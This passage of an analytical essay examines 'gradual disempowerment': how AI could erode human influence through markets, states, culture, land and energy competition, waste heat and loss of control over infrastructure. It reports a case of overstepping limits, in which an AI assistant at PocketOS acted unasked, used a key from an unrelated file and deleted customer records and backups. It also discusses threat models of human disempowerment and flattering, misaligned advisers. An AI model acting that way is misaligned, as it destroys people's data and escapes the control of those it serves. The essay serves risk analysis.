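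Norway and Botswana stayed democratic after finding oil and diamonds, so good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens, at least if they exist before the money arrives. Norway had elected governments and universal suffrage long before companies found oil there in 1969. Botswana discovered large diamond deposits a year after independence and kept holding elections, and its governing party lost power for the first time in 2024. Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions when its oil boom began in the 1990s. One family has ruled the country since independence, and many people remain poor.

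The Gulf monarchy of Qatar shows that a state can treat people generously without needing their labour. Nearly nine in ten people there are foreigners, and they do almost all the private-sector work. The economy needs them far more than it needs most citizens, yet citizens receive free healthcare and well-paid government jobs while migrants have few rights. One explanation is that the rulers want citizens' loyalty and can easily replace an individual migrant. But citizens have little control over whether the generosity continues.

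All these states still depend on people in ways that an automated state might not. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and their taxes and skills still matter. Even the most oil-dependent ruler needs human police, soldiers and clerks, because oil revenue can pay them but can't do their jobs. The comparison with resource-rich states may therefore understate the danger from AI, although Norway and Botswana show that the danger is not inevitable.

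### Bad incentives and culture

The fourth premise is that AI could follow bad incentives more faithfully than people do. Suppose an insurer pays its staff bonuses for rejecting claims. Some will still approve a desperate family's claim out of pity or shame. Software trained to minimise payouts would reject it every time. The same consistency could help people, though, because software can also apply a fair rule without getting tired or taking bribes. AI would make existing incentives stronger, so the harm depends on which incentives firms and governments choose.

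Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture draws on evolution. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, so those that badly damaged the people who held them tended to die out with their communities. That limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, the spread of a harmful idea might no longer depend on any human community surviving.

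The argument's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data for later models. People could then bring out a similar personality in Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, with a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm, but the personality spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

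*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still be the main customers for culture. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. This correction can be slow, as when people smoked for decades before the damage was widely known. If people kept their money and legal rights, they would have time to learn, so the argument about culture depends largely on the arguments about the economy and the state.

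### How pressure passes between systems

The fifth premise is that the links between the systems carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues use this premise to answer an objection they expect many people to raise, that the state will restrain the economy or that public opinion will restrain the state.

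An imaginary dispute over electricity bills shows how this could work. A utility sells 20 billion kWh a year. An automated industry buys 12 billion, 500,000 households buy 5 billion, and other customers buy the rest. The industry's growth requires new power lines that cost $300 million a year, and the state regulator has to decide who pays. If the industry pays for everything, household bills don't change. If the regulator spreads the cost evenly over every kilowatt-hour, the price rises by 1.5 cents, an average household pays $150 more a year, and the industry saves $120 million a year.

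The industry could spend $10 million a year on lawyers and lobbyists to win that decision and still gain far more than it spent, while few households would hire a lawyer over $150. It could also sponsor the local news site and run advertisements about the tax revenue the state would lose if the industry left. Some voters would come to see the higher bills as necessary for prosperity, which would make it safer for politicians to support the industry. Cheaper power would then let the industry expand, giving it more money and influence when the next case came up.

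A steelworks with 10,000 employees might lobby in the same way, but its employees would also pay household electricity bills, vote in local elections and be able to strike. An automated plant with 50 employees has much weaker ties to the town. This pressure can arise without a misaligned AI or a plan to disempower anyone.

An attempt to help could make the town more dependent. If the state taxed the industry and sent every household a $150 credit, the average household would be no worse off at first. But the credit would then depend on the industry's profits, giving the state another reason to protect those profits. The state would have solved an economic problem by making households rely more heavily on it, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden.

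*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares the expectation that another system will solve the problem to a shell game, the street trick in which the pea always seems to be under another cup. Each step is sensible on its own, because states can regulate markets and culture can influence states. The essay notes that experts in one field are especially likely to reason this way, even though AI reduces reliance on people in all these systems at once.

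The tobacco case also shows that corrections can spread through the same links. Medical research changed public opinion, governments taxed and restricted cigarettes, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% more than half a century later. Problems can spread from one system to another, as stated in the fifth premise, but this alone doesn't show that they will spread faster than people can correct them.

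### Conflict and collective action

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that they treat society as passively watching AI take over its institutions. Past changes of this size led to organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI now displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

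People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction about AI can have the opposite effect, because people who expect to lose control may act early enough to keep it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before AI reaches the abilities people fear.

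He expects political camps to form. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI would defend it, and people who had lost work or independence would oppose it. Countries would also respond differently, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Early political choices could have lasting effects, as a British law of 1846 did when it settled the track width for most of the country's railways.

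The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests, revolutions and soldiers who refuse orders, and they argue that AI would weaken these checks. But they don't estimate by how much, or how hard people would use them before they weakened.

A simple model shows why the amount matters. Suppose people lose one unit of influence, and each loss leads to a further loss g times as large. If g is below 1, the total loss is

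1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g).

| Feedback, g | Resistance removes | Remaining feedback | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 |

Feedback that makes matters worse can therefore still lead to only a limited loss of influence. To show that people would lose nearly all their influence, Kulveit and colleagues would need evidence that feedback stays close to or above 1 after people have fought back. Nobody has measured anything like this for a real society. In the electricity example, measuring this would mean finding out whether voters facing higher bills removed the regulator faster than the industry gained influence.

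History doesn't prove Jedlička right either. The machine-breakers lost, even though the government had to send human soldiers against them. Unions later won much more, but they relied mainly on strikes, which work only while employers need workers. Duvenaud thinks conflict could speed up the loss of freedom. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a government might restrict protest to keep functioning, and it would no longer need people to be free to travel to work.

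Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, before unrest interrupted it. His critique is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

### Would everyone lose influence?

The sixth premise concerns humanity as a whole. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response thezvi reproduces, asked when humans were ever in control. He also thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to unite against people, and that lasting checks and balances were more likely. thezvi replied that the argument doesn't involve a conspiracy. He said that nobody has ever controlled civilisation as a whole, but people made the decisions that shaped it, and systems that failed them too badly eventually broke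 down. He added that AI systems that competed with and checked one another would not necessarily protect people, just as competition between humans hasn't protected most wild animals.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more specific objection. If their AI systems were aligned, the few dozen people who lead the most powerful countries and AI companies would have honest and extremely capable advisers, which would warn them that competition was about to make them lose power. Since the leaders would deal with one another repeatedly, each could cooperate as long as the others did. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

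The essay also suggests that people can leave much of the problem until later. A gradual process would give them time to see which harms were real, and they could use AI to help solve them. Moderately misaligned AI also might not last long, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. These systems would either make steady progress or prove so misaligned that an ordinary AI takeover would be the greater danger.

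Honest advice might not be enough. In Critch's scenario, company boards understood that dropping their reviews would hurt everyone, and still failed to agree. An adviser that serves a president faithfully would warn of threats to the president's power, but might not warn of everyone else losing theirs. Citizens would need their own advisers, but Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable systems from them, because such systems could help organise a coup or an effective protest.

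People might also prefer advisers that aren't honest. The essay includes a scenario meant to challenge its own position, in which about 20 companies develop leading AI models and hundreds more sell products based on them. Customers choose systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some investors still want the truth, but they dislike the AI business and start fewer companies in it, so their share of the economy shrinks. The author finds this scenario more convincing than expected, and it requires only mildly misaligned AI that doesn't seek power.

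Much of this disagreement depends on the meaning of "aligned". An AI system that does what its developer wants could still help one company exploit everyone else, while one that did what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought would presumably refuse. The adviser argument works well for the second kind of system, but current alignment methods aim at something much closer to the first.

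The essay's objection therefore changes the conclusion more than it refutes the argument. If the objection is right, a small group keeps its power while most people lose theirs. Kulveit and colleagues would still have described how that could happen without anyone seizing power, but the outcome would be extreme inequality between people.

Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100, counting faster AI catastrophes as well as gradual disempowerment. He would lower this to 5–10% if he considered a future of competing non-human beings worthwhile in itself, so most of the estimate depends on a value judgment rather than a prediction.

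### The premise that carries the most weight

The six premises aren't independent, and the argument can do without some of them, so multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake. At 80% each, that would give the conclusion a 26% chance. Even if AI followed bad incentives no more effectively than people do, institutions could still stop serving people they no longer needed. If the first premise overstated people's current influence, people would start with less to lose.

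The argument depends on the third premise, which contains two claims. The first is that people would lose the influence they have because they are needed. This is true almost by definition, since a firm that has replaced its workers has no reason to keep them healthy for work. The second is that votes and property would also lose their force, which is a prediction about politics that no society has tested.

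Retired people come closest to a test of whether votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. They do little paid work, but in many democracies they receive a large part of public spending, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. This suggests that votes can protect them, but pensioners also have powerful allies in workers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. In a fully automated economy, nobody's work would support pensions, and everyone would depend on the government to carry out what they had voted for.

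A vote has force because officials accept the result, tax offices collect the money and soldiers don't overrule the government. People do this now, and they can refuse orders to ignore an election. If AI systems did it instead, the third premise would depend mainly on whom those systems obeyed when a government and its voters disagreed.

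## Does losing influence mean losing what people need?

People could lose most of their influence over an economy and still live comfortably in it, much as Qatar's citizens live comfortably with little say in government. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs such as food and shelter. Losing influence leads to the worst outcomes only if relative disempowerment tends to become absolute.

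### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 70 serve people and 30 serve machines. The part that serves people grows by 2% a year, and the part that serves machines grows by 20%.

| Year | Serves people | Serves machines | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 10 | 85 | 186 | 31% |
| 20 | 104 | 1,150 | 8% |
| 40 | 155 | 44,093 | 0.3% |

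After 20 years, people have about 50% more than they started with and their living standards have never fallen, but their share has dropped from 70% to about 8%. Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the economy towards its own goals. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The comparison is also a warning, because those peoples became marginal partly because settlers took their land.

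The table assumes that the two parts of the economy never compete for anything. By year 20, total output is about 12.5 times its original level. If every unit of output takes the same amount of electricity and the supply has grown only tenfold, there is enough for only 1,000 of the 1,254 units. The shortfall of 254 units is more than twice all that people receive. Machine industry could absorb it by growing slightly more slowly, but if machines' owners can pay more for electricity, the shortage could fall mostly on people.

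### Bidding for land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment and medicines might become very cheap while food and housing became unaffordable, because AI can produce ideas in abundance but not more land.

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area would generate roughly 10 kilowatts on average, while the food a person eats supplies about 100 watts. If a machine could do a person's work on much less than 10 kilowatts, a landowner might earn more from panels than from wheat. But desert land is sunnier and far cheaper, so panels would probably go there first.

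Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model of production to explain how wages could fall:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. AI systems that can do any job count as additional labour. The wage equals the output that one more worker adds, so it falls as labour becomes more plentiful relative to capital and land.

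For example, let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays fixed, wages halve and the rent on land rises about 500-fold. A day's wage then rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology could bring wages back to their original level, but in this model it would also double rents, so workers still couldn't afford more land. If capital grows only tenfold while labour grows a thousandfold, wages fall by about 87%.

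Barnett thinks technology could raise wages for many years, but he expects innovation to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He stresses that this is a forecast about wages, and that people could still live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

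The model may exaggerate the problem, because people can also find ways to produce food on less land. The Finnish company Solar Foods already makes edible protein from microbes that feed on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. Food made this way would depend more on electricity than on fields, which helps only if people can afford the electricity.

### The horse and the engine

Horses are a useful test of the usual reply to forecasts like Barnett's, which is that comparative advantage would still leave people some work. The United States had over 25 million horses and mules around the First World War, and about 3 million by 1960. Feeding them had taken roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland, which farmers then used for other things. Horses could pull carts as well as ever, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

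The essay *What About The Horses?* argues that people are in a better position than horses were. An AI system would be a perfect substitute for people only if it had the same advantage in every task, such as doing the work of ten programmers, ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. If it can replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, a person who takes over some of the economics frees it for programming. People can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. And people own the AI systems, so they may spend the profits on live music, restaurant meals and other human services.

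Several readers of the essay answered that engines weren't perfect substitutes for horses either. A horse can find its own food, heal and reproduce, and it needs little steering on a familiar road. Buyers chose engines anyway because they were better value overall. Railways even increased demand for horses for a while, until other engines took over the work horses still did.

Another reader pointed out that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new copy of an AI system takes about 20 minutes. If a firm can add another machine for less than the cost of keeping a person alive, scarce machine time no longer protects the person's wage. Even according to the essay, people could produce more and still earn less if the price of what they made fell far enough.

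A reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes that even today, around 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and about a billion can't afford a healthy diet, although they all have a comparative advantage in something.

How long wages hold up depends partly on whether technology helps workers faster than it replaces them. In a simple model that a commenter proposed in *Learning more from horse employment history*, human labour eventually becomes obsolete if automation improves by 10% or more a year while technology that makes people more productive improves by 1–2%. In a model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI first makes human coordinators more valuable, because firms grow larger, and then less valuable as AI improves further.

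### Who would pay for food

If wages failed, feeding everyone would still be cheap for a rich economy. A healthy diet costs around $4.50 per person per day at international prices, or about $13 trillion a year for the whole world, which is about 7% of world output measured the same way. In an economy 12.5 times as large, it would be about 0.5% if food prices stayed the same.

People might not be able to afford what they need. In the example with 1,000 times as much labour and capital, output and land rents both rise about 500-fold. If rent made up a fifth of the cost of food and the other costs didn't change, food would become about 100 times as expensive. Feeding everyone would then take around 1.4% of output. The owners of the machines, or a government that taxed them, could easily pay for that, but a worker whose wage had halved could not buy their own food.

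The clearest difference between people and horses is that people can own property. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people now keep horses largely for entertainment. Those horses depend on their owners' tastes, and people who lived on charity would depend on their donors in a similar way. People who owned farmland or a share of the machine economy would have their own claim to what it produced.

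Most people own too little for this to protect them. The poorest half of the world's adults hold about 2% of its wealth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that unequal ownership matters more when labour loses its value, because everyone has one brain but there is no limit to how much capital one person can accumulate. In the economy that starts at 100 units, feeding the poorer half of humanity takes about 3.5 units at the original prices. In year 20, 2% of the 104 units that serve people would give this half only 2.1 units, while 2% of the whole economy would give it 25. Ownership therefore protects people only if it includes the machine industry and they can take money out.

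Governments could make up the difference. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that redistribution could focus on those who lose their jobs to automation. This reply is persuasive as long as governments still respond to voters, since the money to redistribute would exist.

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that food was not much scarcer in Bengal than in earlier years. Wartime spending raised incomes in Calcutta and drove up the price of rice, while the wages of rural labourers lagged far behind. Other researchers think the harvest was worse than Sen assumed, but in both accounts some people starved because others could pay more for food. Bengal's labourers also had little influence over the British colonial government. Sen later observed that no major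 famine had occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. On this evidence, relative disempowerment is most likely to become absolute, leaving people without what they need, when they lose both their wages and their political influence.

### Supply chains that nobody maintains

People also need water pipes, medicines, spare parts and fertiliser. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that markets could stop supplying resource-intensive goods for people because AI-focused activities would be more profitable. The goods would become more expensive, and then some would disappear.

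People could lose access to what they need if investors can earn much more elsewhere. A falling share of the economy doesn't cause this by itself. In the growth example, people buy about half as much again after 20 years, so a fertiliser factory has more customers than before. But suppose a new water-treatment plant costs $100 million and serves 50,000 households. If investors expect a 6% return, each household has to pay $120 a year towards it, before running costs. If investors can earn 20% from machine industry, they will want 20% from the water plant too. Each household would then have to pay $400 a year, which could make the water unaffordable even if the plant doesn't compete with data centres for land or electricity.

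People could also have to cover fixed costs that they once shared with automated industry. Suppose a factory with fixed costs of $50 million a year makes a million electrical transformers annually, 900,000 of them for automated industry. Each transformer carries $50 of the fixed costs. If automated industry then changes to a voltage that suits its own equipment, the remaining 100,000 transformers must carry $500 each. The factory can still make the transformers that homes need, but they will be much more expensive.

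Something similar is happening with Britain's copper telephone network, which phone companies plan to switch off in January 2027. Most customers are better off with newer connections, but some older and disabled people have emergency alarms that rely on the old lines. After alarms failed during the changeover, the companies agreed in 2023 to pause compulsory switching. The government had noticed the problem and was able to put pressure on the companies.

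Comparative advantage is little help once a supply chain has gone, because a person with a job still can't buy a part that nobody makes. Money helps more, because it can keep suppliers in business. Horses still have vets and farriers because their owners pay for them, and a small but wealthy human population could support its own suppliers too. But a cash payment from the government might come too late if a chemical plant had already closed and its engineers had forgotten how to run it. To avoid this, governments would need to act before shortages began, by keeping essential plants open.

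People might get little warning. In *Organizing Intelligence*, once an economy has divided into firms staffed only by people and firms staffed only by machines, a small improvement in AI can suddenly put the human firms out of business. The model doesn't cover food or water, but sudden closures would be especially dangerous if those firms were the ones maintaining equipment for people.

### Waste heat

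Even a wealthy person with secure supplies depends on the climate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, including energy from power stations that emit no carbon dioxide. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate how much this heat would warm a planet whose energy use kept growing.

The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. The Earth receives an average of 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects about 30%, so it absorbs 238 watts. Over its surface of 510 million square kilometres, this comes to about 120,000 terawatts. The waste heat from this energy use is therefore about 0.017% of absorbed sunlight and currently has a negligible effect on global temperature.

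One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times present energy use. At 25% growth a year, the time needed to reach it is

ln(60) ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ 18 years.

At 2% growth, it would take about 207 years. Binder's growth rates for a fully automated economy are mostly above 25%, although energy use could grow more slowly than output if machines became more efficient.

To find the warming, Balbi and Lingam balance the heat entering the Earth's surface against the heat it radiates, which increases with the fourth power of temperature. Their result is equivalent to

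warming = 288 × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1],

where q is waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight and 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 25% growth | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 0.7°C |
| 10% | 29 | 7°C |
| 100% | 39 | 54°C |

Balbi and Lingam think these temperatures are too low because the formula leaves out other changes in the climate. At 1%, waste heat would add about 2.4 watts per square metre, close to the 2.7 watts they cite for human greenhouse gases today. If the climate responded as it does to greenhouse gases, the eventual warming would probably be closer to 2°C than 0.7°C.

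The warming in the later rows is far more dangerous. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that a rise of around 42°C could eventually cause a planet to lose its oceans. At 25% growth, industry would go from a serious climate problem to a catastrophic one in about a decade.

Solar power adds less heat than fuel does because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that ideal black panels would cause about 30% as much heating as fuel that supplied the same power. Ordinary panels add more heat. A panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity and reflects 5%, on ground that used to reflect 30%, adds about 1.25 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with 2.5 watts for a power station that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity.

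Land for solar panels would run short at about the same scale. Generating 1,200 terawatts would take about 24 million square kilometres of panels in sunny places, around a sixth of the Earth's land. People would therefore face competition for land well before solar-powered industry overheated the planet. Nuclear-powered industry could produce dangerous heat without needing as much land.

Neither comparative advantage nor a cash payment would cool the climate, although wealthy people could protect themselves for a time. Human ownership could help in another way, because owners who live on the same planet have a reason to stop warming it. But each owner would receive all the profit from an extra power station and bear only a tiny part of the warming, so it would take an agreement or a law to make them stop.

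### Land, water and oxygen

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the production web eventually uses up resources including arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. Some are more vulnerable than others. Industry could cover or contaminate farmland with existing technology. It could also pollute rivers, but desalination takes only about 4 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 litres of seawater, so a society with plenty of energy could still supply its homes. Irrigating farms this way would cost much more.

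An oxygen shortage is the least plausible of the three. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon, several times the amount in known reserves, would use up less than 2% of it, roughly the loss people would feel if they moved 130 metres uphill. The carbon dioxide from that burning would do enormous damage to the climate. If all plants died and decayed, along with the organic matter in the soil, the decay would use up less than 1% of the oxygen, and people would starve long before they ran short of it.

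Machines might have a reason to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal. But they could protect equipment with far less energy by sealing it in containers filled with nitrogen, as chip factories already do with silicon wafers. Industrial plants use about 0.2 kilowatt-hours to separate a kilogram of oxygen from air, so removing all of it from the atmosphere would take around 1,300 years of present world energy use. An industry using 60 times as much energy as the world does now could do it in about 22 years, so it is physically possible.

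### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable even if nobody wanted them to. They call this process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon in a chip or carbon compounds in a body.

Ellen sets out the argument in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. A self-sufficient AI system would have to make replacements for its many parts as they wore out. Its hardware and software would also change as it learned and repaired itself. Some changes would happen to affect the surroundings in ways that helped more parts of the same kind exist, so those parts would become more common, as in natural selection. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, while people can survive only in a narrow range of temperatures. Over time, the surroundings would come to suit the machines and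 become deadly to people. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years.

Humans also change their surroundings, but they need a living planet to survive. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, argues in nine steps that machines would have no such built-in reason to stop. The crucial fifth step is the claim that an AI system would need more control over its own parts than any system could have. If it is false, a well-designed system could find and remove harmful changes. The summary doesn't try to prove this claim, and aims only to show that the conclusion is plausible.

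As a rough calculation, suppose one part in a million has a harmful change that makes it spread 1% faster than the others with each generation of replacements. Parts with this change would take about 1,400 generations to become as common as all the rest combined. With yearly replacements, they would need an advantage of about 3% to do this within 500 years, so Landry's estimate isn't absurd. But if inspections removed 2% of the harmful parts in each generation, parts with a 1% advantage would become rarer.

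Critics think AI could be very good at such inspections. One told Ellen that a large population of AI copies could keep checking one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed. Ellen replied that correcting a flipped bit is easy, but noticing how thousands of machines jointly affect their surroundings is much harder. Inspections would also leave in place the changes they couldn't detect, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria alive. This is a real problem for any inspector, but it doesn't show that every undetected change will harm people, or that the harm will stay undetected once it damages rivers or harvests.

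The timing is also uncertain. In a discussion of Ellen's *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a reader suspected the effect might be too small to measure before the sun destroyed the Earth. Ellen gave several reasons to expect faster change, such as the speed of copying software, but said the rate still had to be calculated.

The argument also moves too quickly from machines having different needs to machines changing the whole planet. A furnace can melt silicon at about 1,400°C while its operators stand a few metres away, because the heat is contained. Machines can usually create the conditions they need inside an enclosure, which is far easier than changing the whole atmosphere. Heat, pollution and land use do extend beyond the enclosure, so the parts of the argument that rely on them are stronger. Substrate-needs convergence is a reasonable warning that good intentions at the start may not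 last for centuries, but its proponents haven't shown that human extinction is inevitable.

### Moving industry into space

Machines don't need air or a mild climate, so they could work away from Earth. Balbi and Lingam consider moving industry into space as one of three possible futures for a technological species, along with ending growth and dying out. Industry in space could spread its waste heat over a much larger area, or use planets and moons where nothing lives.

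Space has some advantages for machines. A panel in a suitable orbit receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre almost continuously, several times the average in a desert. Lifting a kilogram into low orbit takes a minimum of about 9 kilowatt-hours of energy, which costs around a dollar, although rocket launches currently cost far more. But cooling is harder without air or water. A one-gigawatt data centre at about room temperature would need roughly a square kilometre of radiator giving off heat from both sides.

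Firms would probably leave Earth only when launching equipment cost less than land, energy and permits on the ground. People could suffer from high land prices for years before that happened. The first factories in space would also need chips and machines from Earth, so early expansion there could increase demand here.

When a critic of Ellen's *The Control Problem* pointed out that machines had the rest of the solar system, Ellen answered that they would never all decide to leave. Some would stay because it was easier, and they would continue to spread. The critic cited most Hindus' refusal to eat cows in India as evidence that a society can resist material temptation for many generations. Another reader replied that this custom had an economic reason, since it lets landless families keep a cow that grazes elsewhere. Ellen thought examples from human society missed the point about self-sufficient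 machines.

Moving machine industry into space would therefore relieve the pressure on people only if somebody could limit that industry on Earth. It could then keep growing in space without using up people's land or overheating their climate. Without a limit, Earth would remain the cheapest place for many kinds of production.

### If machines lived well

Someone could object that even human extinction might be no loss overall if the machines that replaced people led good lives. This objection depends largely on whether machines can have lives that go well or badly.

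The bleakest possibility is a society with technology far beyond today's and nobody conscious in it, which Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* (2014) and compares to a Disneyland without children. Competition could gradually produce such a society if artificial minds lost every feature that didn't make them more productive, and consciousness was one of those features. Its factories would look equally impressive whether or not anyone inside enjoyed anything, and there is no agreed test for telling the two cases apart.

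The economist Robin Hanson is more accepting of successors unlike ourselves. He argues that our descendants would probably develop values strange to us even without AI, and that AI systems that grow out of human culture are descendants of a kind. A villager from 1500 might be appalled by a modern city, but few of its residents think their ancestors should have prevented it. On this view, much of the fear of AI is an old fear of change, and insisting that our successors share our values would be selfish.

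This comparison is most convincing for changes between generations. It is a much weaker reason for people alive now to give up their food or homes. Someone has no right to evict a homeowner just because they would enjoy the house more, and people don't lose their claims to their own lives because a machine could get more pleasure from the same electricity. Parents may also reasonably want their children to have a future, even if other beings could flourish in the children's place.

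Someone who cares only about total welfare might reject these claims. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which artificial minds with experiences receive 99.99% of resources and people receive 0.01%. The artificial minds would have nearly everything they could have had, and people might still be very rich because the economy would be so large. If world output grew a thousandfold, 0.01% of it would be worth about $20 trillion a year, more than the $13 trillion it now costs to feed everyone. But if higher land rents made food 100 times as expensive, the same share would feed fewer than one person in 60. People would then be safer with a guaranteed amount of farmland and energy than with a fixed percentage of output.

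## Keeping control of infrastructure people depend on

A guaranteed supply of energy or farmland protects people only if they can make the relevant systems provide it. Human shareholders might own every power station in a country, and a minister might have the legal right to close any of them, yet nobody might know how to change the way the grid runs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a permanent version of this, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

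According to the same paper, people can keep meaningful control without supervising every action or understanding every component. They need institutions that let them shape the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. The paper also distinguishes how much influence people have now from their risk of losing it permanently. A city that lets a computer run its flood gates during a storm has little influence that night, but its risk of permanent loss is small if its engineers take over again in the morning. The risk may be larger in a city whose engineers have never tried to take over, even if officials sign every order.

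### Skill, readability and speed

Operators can lose control by getting out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The two groups contained different patients, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill come to depend on machines to repair their own faults, which the machines may not be able to do.

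A theoretical model from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative extends this to whole communities. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add to shared knowledge. Very accurate AI agents give them less reason to make the effort, so shared knowledge declines, with a tipping point. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate agents do more harm than good. If the model is right, operators may be least prepared to take over from the most reliable systems.

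Practice helps less if operators can't tell what the machine is doing. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes overrode crews who were trying to correct a problem, and also masked one another's faults or compensated for them until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, software that relied on one faulty sensor pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots pulled it back up. All 189 people on board died. The study also found that crews were central to resolving such faults, usually by changing which automated systems controlled what.

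Some systems act before anyone can intervene. In August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one, where old code began sending orders without stopping. Knight made over four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, although its shareholders and managers had full legal control of the company throughout. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

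Automatic halts can help when systems act too fast for people to follow. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within about half an hour. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. People had chosen the rule for the halt in advance, so they had some control over the event, but such rules work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

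AI agents can cause similarly fast damage outside finance. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), an opinion piece in an advocacy group's publication, The Washington Stand, describes an AI assistant that ran into a login error at the software company PocketOS and tried to fix it without being asked. The assistant found a digital key in an unrelated file and deleted three months of customer records, along with every backup, in nine seconds. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

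### The cloud outages of late 2025

The longest of the major cloud outages of late 2025 began at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a program that keeps the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia up to date. Several copies of the program run independently so that the others can continue if one fails. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list during routine cleanup. This left the service with no address, and the automation couldn't fix the error.

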